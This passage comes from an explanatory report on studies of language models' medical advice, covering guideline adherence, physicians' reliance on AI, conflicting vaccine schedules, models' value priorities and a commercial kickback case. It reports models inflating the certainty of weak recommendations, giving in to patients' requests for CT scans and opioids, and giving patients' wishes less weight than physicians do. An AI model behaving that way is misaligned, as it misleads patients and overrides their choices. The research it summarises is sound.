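In a second task, Tan and colleagues cut each conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and had the models write the reply. The replies agreed with the guideline in only 22% to 63% of cases, with GPT-5 scoring highest. The design probably understates the models' ability, because a sensible reply that asked another question before recommending anything could count as a miss. All eight models also date from August 2025 or earlier. Still, the models were much better at recognising a recommendation than at applying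 it.

### Firm wording for weak recommendations

Maida and colleagues tested whether a model preserves the strength of a guideline's recommendations when it passes them on. They wrote a short patient case for each of the 59 recommendations in four guidelines of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. In December 2025 they gave the cases to GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's ordinary web interface and asked for the most appropriate management according to current guidelines. Three experts judged, yes or no and by majority, whether each answer's content agreed with the guideline and whether its wording fitted the strength of the recommendation and the evidence behind it. An answer failed on wording if, for example, it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation.

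| Recommendations | Number | Content agreed with the guideline | Wording fitted the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 44 | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak | 15 | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| All, after a changed prompt | 59 | 96.6% | 94.9% |

GPT-5.2 gave the guideline's advice about equally often for weak and strong recommendations. But in ten of the 15 cases with a weak recommendation, it worded the advice badly, mostly by making it sound firmer than the panel had (certainty inflation). An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because 14 of those 15 answers had the right content.

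With only 15 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval around 5 out of 15 is wide, from about 12% to 62%, though even the top of that range is well below the 86% for strong recommendations. The published subgroup counts of well-worded answers total 43 when split by strength and 45 when split by evidence, against 44 overall, but these discrepancies are too small to matter. A more serious worry is that the experts knew each recommendation's grades while they judged the wording. They needed the grades to make the comparison, but knowing that a recommendation was weak may have made them quicker to judge an answer too firm. The study also used only one model and one answer per case.

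For the last row of the table, the researchers resubmitted every case with an added instruction to match the wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. Well-worded answers rose from 44 to 56 out of 59. A large improvement is unsurprising, because the instruction came close to telling the model what the experts would be marking. Still, GPT-5.2 was able to produce suitable wording and often did not do so by default. A doctor in a hurry is unlikely to type such an instruction, but a company building a medical product could include it in the product's standing instructions.

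Johnson and Gaissmaier found nearly the opposite fault. They tested 35 models on the Task Force's 142 recommendations, using questions from simulated members of the public, such as whether a 70-year-old man who has smoked should have a scan for an aortic aneurysm. Another language model rated the replies. In 2025, it classed 98% of them as equivocating or telling the user to seek more information. In 2026, with a newer set of models, that share was 85%. Over the same period, the best model's agreement with the Task Force rose from 67% to 88%.

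Agreement varied widely by grade. In 2026, it was highest, at 95%, for grade C, where the Task Force itself leaves the choice to doctors and patients. A model could do well there by hedging on everything, without knowing anything about the topic. Agreement was lowest, at 41%, for grade I, which means that the evidence is insufficient. A patient who is told only to talk to a doctor, and not that nobody has good evidence either way, may assume that the doctor has the answer. Yet when Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for the letter grade outright, the best model of 2026 gave the right one for 134 of the 142 recommendations. As with GPT-5.2, the model could give the grade when asked, but ordinary answers tended to leave it out.

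The audience may explain the difference. The questions about polyps read like a clinician's and asked for guideline-based management, while the questions about screening came from laypeople, with whom developers train models to be cautious. But the two studies used different models, topics and raters, so this is a guess. Whether a model is always firm or always hedges, the person asking cannot tell a recommendation that nearly everyone should follow from one that depends on what they want.

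### Old guidelines and foreign ones

A model's training text ends at some date, but guideline panels keep revising their advice. A few days after the new hepatitis B guideline came out in 2024, Siepmann and colleagues questioned GPT-4 about five cases where the old and new editions differed. Without the new guideline, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 edition, and seven physicians judged 51% of its answers consistent with the new one. That figure rose to 91% when the researchers attached the new guideline. Five cases is a tiny sample and the model is long out of date, but a much larger test has now found the same pattern.

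That test comes from Google. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, used 436 monographs from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work in which each monograph covers a condition or other clinical topic. The monographs are a publisher's synthesis of guidelines and evidence, with expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or equivocal. The researchers built and graded their cases in four steps:

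1. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, converted each monograph into lists of diagnoses, tests and complications, plus a treatment tree whose branches depended on such things as severity, other illnesses and earlier treatment. Automatic checks compared the result with the original.
2. From each listed item or path through a tree, the same model wrote two to four patient cases with marking criteria. A further check sent back cases that departed from the monograph.
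3. The American monographs yielded 32,621 cases, of which the researchers used 3,200 for the main test. They made 630 more from recommendations that had changed between December 2025 and September 2026, and 731 pairs from differences between the American and international editions.
4. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded each management plan from 1, for a major deviation such as an unsafe dose, to 4, for a plan that matched the monograph or chose a clinically appropriate alternative. Adherence is the share of plans that scored 4.

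The automatic grader and physicians gave the same score to 178 of 200 plans. Only one of those plans contained what the physicians considered a major deviation, so the comparison barely tests how well the grader detects dangerous advice.

Seven Gemini models averaged 70.9% adherence to recently changed guidance without help. Many of their failures were advice that would have been correct a year earlier. Web search raised adherence by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the updated guidelines raised it by 15.0. When the researchers supplied the superseded edition instead, every model scored well below its unaided result. A hospital that doesn't update the guidelines loaded into its software could therefore get worse advice than if it had loaded none.

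The paired regional cases are close to a test that could help explain the American defaults discussed earlier. The researchers gave a model the same type of patient, told it which region the patient was in, and graded its answer against that region's edition. In the first two rows below, the values in the middle two columns follow from the averages they reported.

| What the model had | American cases | International cases | Gap in percentage points |
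|---|---|---|---|
| The case and the region | about 69% | about 58% | 11.1 |
| Web search as well | about 69% | about 62% | about 6.5 |
| The matching edition as well | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

Unaided models did worse outside the United States, and giving them the right document closed only about half of the gap. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe models that mentioned National Health Service pathways, the 999 emergency number and Hartmann's solution (a British name for a common intravenous fluid) but still applied criteria more typical of American practice. A British doctor skimming such an answer would see familiar local terms and have little reason to suspect that the criteria came from elsewhere. In this study, "international" mostly means Britain and Europe, so the gap may well be larger for patients in poorer countries.

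Models adhered to guidelines more closely when given condensed extracts than when given full monographs. With the right extract, the best model reached 96.2% adherence on the main set of cases, compared with 83.1% unaided. Supplying the correct full monograph did not bring adherence close to 100%, apparently because a monograph covers many kinds of patient and the model has to find the part that applies.

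The researchers tested only Gemini models, from the smaller Flash and Flash Lite ranges, and used models from the same family to extract the criteria, write the cases and mark the answers. A model may give higher marks to answers phrased like its own. The figures may not hold for Claude or GPT models, though any model trained on similar text probably also tends to follow old and American guidance.

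### What nine physicians did with the advice

Bergamaschi and colleagues also divided 200 of the cases among nine board-certified primary care physicians. For each case, the physician wrote a management plan, using ordinary references if they wished, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. Adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The revisions raised the grades of 51 plans and lowered the grades of six.

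The physicians changed their plans most often on specialist cases, which were less familiar to them. Their adherence on these cases doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%, and they left only 7.5% of their plans unchanged, compared with 22.1% for ordinary clinic patients. This is good if the advice is good, but any slant in the advice would also have the most effect where doctors are least able to notice it. Trials of automation bias test this more directly by giving doctors wrong advice. The physicians here did filter at least some of the advice, and one rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. But revisions added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases and dropped a necessary test in 3.5%.

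The rise of nearly 20 points is hard to interpret as better care. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from physicians taking a second look at their plans. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care outside these physicians' usual work, which lowered the first score. The scoring also penalized omissions more than excess. A physician writes down the next few sensible steps, while a model can easily list every test in the monograph. A physician who copies that list into the plan will score higher. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge this and connect it to the finding that models recommend costlier care than physicians do.

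The study scored physicians on adherence to guidelines, which is an incomplete measure for decisions that depend on patients' preferences. The written cases gave a history, examination findings and test results, but the design did not incorporate the patient's preferences for a shared decision. A physician who chose a gentler treatment because many of her patients prefer it could have lost marks. The study is therefore decent evidence that doctors shift their plans towards a model's recommendations, but much weaker evidence that patients would have wanted those changes.

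### When two authorities disagree

An instruction to follow clinical guidelines is incomplete when two respected bodies publish incompatible ones. American parents have faced this problem with childhood vaccines since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, began to disagree with the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the paediatricians' professional society.

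In late 2025 the CDC dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, according to ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*. AJMC reported on 5 January 2026 that the agency had cut its childhood schedule from 17 diseases to 11. Later that month the AAP published a schedule that kept its routine recommendations. Public Health Communications Collaborative's *AAP childhood vaccine schedule drives debate about safety and necessity* points out that a dozen major health and medical organisations endorsed the AAP's version and that the CDC's change did not rest on new safety data.

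Court action then made it less clear what the CDC's schedule was. Medical groups sued, and a court temporarily blocked the changes in March, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). By June the government was seeking a faster appeal, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. President Trump also signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, which Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* describes as a response to a legal setback. At a hearing in October, a government lawyer argued that a block on new appointments was preventing the CDC's vaccine advisers from meeting, according to Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Meanwhile, many paediatricians had stopped sending families to the CDC for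 information and some were writing their own materials, according to Brown's *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026).

The hepatitis B dispute also shows that weakening a recommendation can steer people as much as strengthening one. ABC News describes a computer model that followed 3.6 million hypothetical babies for 20 years. For babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus, the researchers compared giving everyone a dose at birth with "shared clinical decision-making", in which parents and clinicians decide case by case. In the simulation, the second policy led to 83% more chronic infections. This projection depends on assumptions about what parents would choose. But if it is roughly right, a panel affects children's health when it labels a decision a matter of preference, and a medical AI model that faithfully repeated the new label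 would spread that effect.

No one appears to have published a test of which of the two schedules language models follow. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* measured models' accuracy on 14 vaccines in three languages, and the models averaged 84.8% for hepatitis B. But scoring accuracy requires an answer key, and the CDC's January schedule and the AAP's would give different answers for the disputed vaccines.

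The Google results suggest that a model without retrieval would probably recommend something close to the AAP's schedule, because most of its training text predates the split, and that a model with retrieval would tend to follow whichever document it received. A model with retrieval might also find a page from January and present the shorter schedule as current, although a court has since blocked that schedule. Researchers could test this by asking several models the same parent's question with the CDC's document, the AAP's, both, and neither, and recording whether each answer mentions that the authorities disagree.

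Some operators choose which guidance a model follows by restricting its sources. The White House launched a chatbot called America.gov in September 2026 and promised answers "only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder describes asking it 37 questions on vaccines, autism and other subjects, and reports that its health answers cite the CDC and other agencies under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A service that drew only on the AAP's publications would also have chosen a side in advance.

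### Consistency and its cost

The best argument for guideline-based models is that decisions made without guidelines are often arbitrary. Britain founded its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in 1999 partly to stop treatment from being rationed by postcode. If two patients with the same disease and the same wishes receive different operations because they live in different towns, the variation benefits neither of them. Young and Matthews found with opioid doses that models can be at least as arbitrary. Tying models to one standard would presumably narrow the range of their recommendations.

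Guidelines also make advice easier to check if the software shows the passage it used. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a retrieval system over 300 NICE guidelines averaging about 9,600 words each. The right passage was among the system's top ten results for 99.1% of test queries. On a separate set of 70 questions, retrieval raised one model's faithfulness, meaning how far the source text supported its answers, by 64.7 percentage points to 99.5%. A doctor with the passage on screen can see whether NICE wrote "offer", its usual verb for a strong recommendation, or "consider", for a weaker one. A faithfulness score might stay high even if an answer swapped the two verbs.

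But a shared standard also spreads its own mistakes. Before 2021, a model that followed guidelines perfectly would have used the race-adjusted kidney equation for every patient. When doctors practice differently, some avoid a guideline panel's error, and their results may help expose it. If most doctors consult models that follow the same panel, there will be fewer differing results to compare.

Guidelines also fit some patients badly. Most address one disease at a time, and Bergamaschi and colleagues note that doctors often have sound reasons to depart from them, including a patient's other illnesses and preferences. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, diabetes and arthritis might qualify for a dozen drugs under three guidelines, each sensible by itself, but want to take as few pills as possible. Software that consistently follows the guidelines will steer her towards all twelve drugs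 unless it prompts her for her preferences.

How much these arguments matter depends on the recommendation. When a recommendation is strong and the evidence is good, nearly every informed patient would choose the same thing, so consistent advice does little harm. But the panel expected patients to differ in their choices when it made a weak recommendation, so giving them all the same advice defeats its purpose. A guideline-based model can treat the two differently only if each recommendation keeps its grade. Maida and colleagues suggest giving the model the grades along with the guideline's text, or using an output format that shows the recommendation and the quality of the evidence separately.

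Developers who optimise for adherence scores have little incentive to make a model ask what the patient wants. In a test like Google's, which allows one reply to a finished case, a model that asked first would probably lose marks for not recommending a treatment.

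## Which values do models apply when reasonable doctors disagree?

Guidelines cannot settle some medical decisions because every option means giving up something good. Asking a model about its values doesn't help much in understanding what it recommends in these cases, since models, like doctors, often make choices that don't fit the values they state. Researchers can learn more by giving models and doctors the same dilemmas and working out which priorities would explain their choices.

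In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this with a tool called VALUEPRISM. Kohane, who ran the earlier experiment on clinic appointments, was part of the team.

### Fifty dilemmas with two answers

Each VALUEPRISM case describes a patient and offers two mutually exclusive recommendations. In one case, a girl born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation have become disproportionate. The doctor can either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and give comfort care. The law and the hospital's policy allow both.

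The researchers built and used the cases in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, borrowing the type of conflict from patients described in the medical literature.
2. It tagged each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards four values: autonomy (following what the patient wants), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (not causing harm that a doctor could have predicted) and justice (treating people fairly and sharing resources fairly). Software rejected cases in which one option was plainly better all round.
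3. One physician approved, edited or rejected each draft, and a second independently approved or rejected the result. Of 110 drafts, 50 survived. Physicians had edited 24 of those and changed the value tags in 18.
4. In January 2026, 12 models from 12 companies answered every case ten times, under instructions to act as an experienced physician and recommend one option. Between January and June, 25 American physicians answered every case once. Nobody showed the tags to the models or the physicians.

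To infer priorities from the choices, the researchers turned the tags into numbers: +1 for promotes, 0 for neutral and −1 for violates. For each value, they subtracted the second option's number from the first's. The difference, Δ, runs from −2 to 2 and shows how much the first option favours that value. They then assumed that

logit(p) = w(A)Δ(A) + w(B)Δ(B) + w(N)Δ(N) + w(J)Δ(J)

Here p is the chance of choosing the first option, logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and each w is the weight the decision-maker gives to one of the four values.

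One VALUEPRISM case is a choice between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and discharging them. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose discharge promotes autonomy and is neutral on the other three. The weights below are illustrative.

| Value | Hold | Discharge | Δ | Weight | Weight × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
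| Beneficence | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Justice | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | | | −1.1 |

The chance of choosing the hold is 1/(1 + e^1.1), or about 0.25. If the weight on autonomy were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the total would be 0.3 and the chance would rise to about 0.57. The researchers ran this calculation in reverse, starting with how often each decision-maker chose each option and using a computer to find the weights that best fitted those choices.

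Finally, they converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. They divided each weight by 0.262, took the exponential, and divided each result by the sum of all four. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The conversion widens the differences between the weights, and those in the example become roughly 72%, 16%, 7% and 5%. An autonomy share of 72% therefore doesn't mean that someone sided with the patient's wishes in 72% of cases.

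### Steady models and divided doctors

Chandak and colleagues used entropy to measure how much the answers to each case varied. Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of 0, so each of them made the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to an 18-to-7 split among the 25 physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

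These figures compare a model with itself and 25 physicians with one another. A physician who answered the same case ten times would probably be consistent too, but each physician answered only once, so the study can't show this. Even so, a patient who sees several doctors has a good chance of hearing both views, while one who asks the same model again will almost always get the same answer.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly also wouldn't reveal that physicians disagree about it, because the models answered about as consistently on the cases that split the physicians as on the others. The explanations might give a hint, since most mentioned values on both sides before making a recommendation. Even when the researchers removed the instruction to choose and retested ten of the models, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the two options.

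Models' recommendations also held fairly steady when researchers reworded a case. In a test of three models, paraphrasing the value-laden parts of a case changed the recommendation in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of those parts, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, changed it in 23%. The models therefore responded to the values in a case, but most recommendations stayed the same after the reversal. Some probably should have, because a case usually contains other reasons for the same choice.

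### Less weight on the patient's wishes

The table gives the inferred priorities of the physicians as a group and of six of the models.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
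| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

To judge whether a model's priorities were unusual, Chandak and colleagues compared its distance from the physicians' pooled profile with individual physicians' distances from a pool of their colleagues. Eight models fell within the distance that covered 95% of the physicians. The four exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, which each gave autonomy a share of between 6.1% and 12.8%.

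These shares can be converted back into choices. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the reverse, and they are otherwise equal. The pooled physicians' weights imply that about 56% would choose the option that respects the patient's wishes, while GPT-5.2's weights imply 22%. Since GPT-5.2 rarely changes its answer to a given case, the 22% is best read as the share of such cases in which it would follow the patient's wishes.

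Eight models fell within the physicians' range, but a model could do so and still give one value less weight than any physician did. The range is based on a distance that combines all four values, and the physicians varied widely, with autonomy shares from 16.7% to 81.3%. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less weight than any of the 25 physicians. Two of those six, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.6, were still among the eight models within the range.

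The physicians' range is also partly noise, because each physician's profile comes from only 50 single answers. To allow for this, a second analysis pulled the physicians' profiles towards their average, which narrowed the range. Four more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then probably fell outside it.

These findings do not show that the models value autonomy too little. An earlier version of the research, *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, said some models "significantly underweight patient autonomy", which implies a correct weight exists. The revised text says only that they gave it less weight than the panel did. The panel included no patients, and most of its members came from American academic hospitals. Doctors elsewhere might defer less to patients' wishes. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) called for an international effort to collect such decisions from lay people as well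 as professionals.

### How much depends on the tags?

A profile's accuracy depends on the tags it is based on. If two doctors disagree about whether an involuntary hold violates justice, they will infer different priorities from the same choice. To check the tags, eight physicians who had helped to build or approve the cases tagged them again without seeing the original tags. Pairs of these physicians agreed on 59% of tags on average, and most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all.

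With the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and two kept the same order for all four values. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable, with 59 of the 66 possible pairs keeping their order (Kendall's tau = 0.788). GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers kept the original tag wherever the new taggers had no majority, which happened for more than a third of the tags. So there is decent evidence that GPT-5.2 chooses differently from these physicians, but weaker evidence that beneficence is the reason.

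GPT-5.2 also drafted the cases on which it was later tested, and it's hard to say which way that would bias its results. OpenAI paid for part of the research, though the findings were unfavorable to its model.

In July 2026, the researchers repeated the test with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its autonomy share was 12.0%, about double that of GPT-5.2, and its distance from the physicians fell just inside the limit. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

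### When a patient states a preference

Every VALUEPRISM case includes what the patient or family wants. Basu instead left out any preference to measure each model's default value orientation, then added one to see how much the advice changed.

The pilot used only two cases, drawn from 98,759 anonymised notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Four models received each case under 13 conditions. In one condition, the patient stated no preference. In the other 12, the patient took one of two opposite positions on one of six topics: autonomy, length versus quality of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, or natural versus conventional treatment. Each model answered once per case and condition,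 giving 104 answers in total.

Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu's sensitivity index is the average change in this score divided by 4, the largest possible change.

| Model | Default score | Sensitivity index | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
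| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

The index ranged from 0.13 to 0.27, which corresponds to the modest shifts described earlier. Basu also reports the change as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't match the index. The models' answers mentioned every preference, so a doctor who reads "given your wish to avoid side effects" above a recommendation may assume that the wish shaped it, when the same recommendation might have appeared anyway.

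The index probably makes the models look less responsive to patients' preferences than they were. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 in both cases, so it could move by two points at most. That limited its index to 0.5, and its actual index was more than half of that. Some preferences also shouldn't change the advice. For example, a patient with chest discomfort probably needs the same first tests whatever they think of natural remedies.

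The tiny sample and the self-rated scores are more serious problems. With only two cases, GPT-5.2's default of 3.5 is the average of a 4 for the heart patient and a 3 for the cancer patient. No clinician checked whether the recommendations scored 4 were more aggressive than those scored 2, and different models may use the scale differently. A model could also change its recommendation substantially while giving it the same score. The pilot therefore can't support a ranking of the four models. It is useful mainly as a method for measuring defaults, which Basu hopes could supply the content of value labels.

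Basu also tested six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Of the two that worked best, one had the model score each treatment against several criteria, and the other had it state its own default before and after reading the preference. Each raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four of eight conditions (50%) to five (62.5%). Telling the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly lowered the index. None of the differences was statistically significant.

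### More tests than doctors order

A model's defaults can also show in how much care it recommends. Xi found that models recommended costlier tests and referrals than physicians did, and Chen and colleagues found that models suggested tests more readily than drugs. Later research has mostly had similar results.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten physicians whether patients could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or some other medical resource. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. But the researchers defined "unnecessary" by the majority vote of three physicians, which creates some of the gap because at least two of the three must agree with their own majority. The models were also small or old.

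The excess often grew when the researchers changed how a patient came across, for instance by adding a "really" or an "I'm not sure" to the message. Because some of these edits may have slightly changed the medical picture, Gourabathina and colleagues looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after an edit to the patient's gender or tone. The physicians' accuracy barely changed in these cases, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 percentage points and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell by 13.0.

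Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) had models and physicians work through diagnostic cases by asking questions and ordering tests, with a price on each test. OpenAI's o3 spent an average of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. Decision-makers who spent more also tended to be more accurate, so the extra money was not simply wasted. But when Microsoft ran o3 inside a system designed to manage its choices, spending fell to $4,735 and accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%. A large part of o3's spending therefore came from default behavior that better design could change.

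The best comparison with doctors who were treating the patients is less clear-cut. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* used the admission notes of 100 patients at a Boston hospital. The clinicians had ordered an average of 1.41 imaging studies per patient. Llama 3 ordered 1.54, about 9% more, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 1.83, about 30% more. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the clinicians did not overlap. The researchers had tuned the prompts for both models, so neither figure shows what an ordinary user would get. Still, both gaps are far smaller than the threefold gap in Xi's comparison.

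Chen and colleagues suspected that models favour tests over drugs because companies fear lawsuits. In simulated emergency visits reported in *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models gave in to patients' requests for CT scans 44.0% of the time and to requests for opioids 27.2% of the time. *SycoEval-EM* suggests that models give more weight to immediate harms than to delayed and uncertain ones, such as radiation exposure or an incidental finding that leads to more procedures. That weighting would itself be a value judgement. The two explanations are compatible, and neither experiment could separate them.

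Some models also appear to give little weight to cost. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), models tended to prescribe more ingredients and higher total doses than physicians, who typically also considered what the patient could afford. This suggests that the tendency to favor more care doesn't always involve using fewer drugs.

### Does one model narrow the range of advice?

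Even if every answer a model gives is defensible, millions of people could get the same answer where doctors would have given them different ones. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture". In the median VALUEPRISM case, the physicians split 18 to seven. Following one model would change the advice of seven physicians if its answer matched the majority's, and of 18 if it didn't.

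*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models' ratings of preventive services varied far less than those of real physicians. The researchers gave the models a survey that 137 physicians had answered in 2017 about which preventive services to discuss with two patients. Each model answered as 137 simulated physicians of varying age, sex and experience. For short visits, 38% of the real physicians made discussing diet, exercise and weight a priority, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians.

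A short description of a doctor's age and workload gives a model little reason to vary its answers, so the experiment is weaker evidence of narrowing than it first appears. The models were also from 2025, and five of the seven were smaller versions of their makers' main models. Narrower advice wasn't always worse, since in three of the four scenarios, four of the seven models chose services that would add more years of life per service than those the physicians chose.

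The 12 models in VALUEPRISM had quite different priorities. The average distance between two models' profiles was 0.100, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, compared with 0.114 between two physicians. Chandak and colleagues could not distinguish that difference from chance. But the models agreed with each other about what to do more often than the physicians did. Depending on the pair, two models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, and two physicians in 38% to 82%. Part of this gap arises because the comparison used each model's most common answer out of ten, which removes some random disagreement. A second model is therefore a weaker substitute for a second opinion than its different priorities would suggest.

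The usual alternative to a model is one doctor, who may be just as opinionated. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) examined why medical spending on older Americans varies so much between regions, using surveys that asked physicians how they would treat hypothetical patients and asked older people what care they would want. Some physicians, labeled "cowboys", consistently recommended more intensive care than guidelines supported. Others, labeled "comforters", consistently recommended palliative care for the very ill.

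Those two groups, together with how often physicians asked patients to come back, explained about 60% of the regional variation in end-of-life spending. Patients' preferences explained much less. Cutler and colleagues estimated that 35% of end-of-life spending in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, reflected physicians' beliefs unjustified by either the evidence or patients' preferences. The researchers compared regions and could not match individual patients with their doctors, but the result makes it hard to argue that doctors' advice varies because they adapt to their patients.

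Variation in doctors' recommendations does little good by itself if it ignores what patients want. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients would want surgery if they understood the options, and 40 would not. If doctors recommend surgery 60% of the time, regardless of what each patient wants, their advice suits 36 of the first group and 16 of the second, or 52 in all. A model that recommended surgery to everyone would do better, because its advice would suit 60.

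If patients got a second opinion from an independent doctor, 76 of the 100 would hear the option they prefer from at least one of the two doctors, but asking the same model twice would leave the number at 60. The 40 who never heard their preferred option from the model would always be those who would rather avoid surgery. A recommendation based on each patient's preferences could in principle suit all 100, whether it came from a doctor or a model.

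Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared algorithms are less harmful than critics suppose. They write mainly about hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If every employer ranks applicants the same way, that may change who misses out on a job, but not how many people do. This argument applies poorly to medicine because, except for transplants and intensive care beds, there is no fixed number of patients who can be recommended treatment. If a shared model recommends against surgery for a patient, that patient could get the same advice everywhere.

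They also argue that bias may be easier to detect and correct in one system than in many, and this argument carries over better. A developer can retrain a model, whereas nobody could have changed the beliefs of all the cowboys at once.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. If everyone shares the same information and picks whatever looks best so far, a good option with a few unlucky early results may never be tried again. In their simulations, people divided into separate groups identified the better of two options more often than people who all shared information. Clinical trials reduce this danger in medicine by deliberately testing options that doctors might otherwise drop, but not every treatment gets a trial.

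An opinionated model differs from an opinionated doctor mainly in scale. A doctor with unusual priorities affects the patients of one practice, where a colleague may disagree, while a model's priorities affect everyone who uses it and can change for all of them on the same day. If a service had replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol, its usual advice would have changed in 12% of the VALUEPRISM dilemmas without any new medical evidence.

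As one remedy, Chandak and colleagues discuss showing doctors the answers of several models with different priorities. They point out that choosing the models for such a jury is itself a value judgement. A jury of the 12 models they tested would probably still give the patient's wishes less weight than the physicians did, because each model did so individually.

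## Can advertising and other commercial interests change what a model recommends?

The biases described so far are mostly by-products of how developers build models. Drug companies can also pay to bias recommendations, and one did so in medical software before doctors were consulting language models.

### The opioid alert

Practice Fusion made software that doctors used to keep patients' records. It included clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or recommendations specific to each patient. When a patient's record met certain criteria, an alert appeared on the doctor's screen.

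Drug companies have paid to influence alerts that doctors see in electronic health records. In the main deal, Practice Fusion solicited and received nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe its extended-release opioids, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* reports that drug companies helped set the criteria for when alerts appeared, and that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. In some cases the companies also drafted the wording, according to DocWire News' *Electronic Health Records Company Practice Fusion Inc to Pay 145 Million*.

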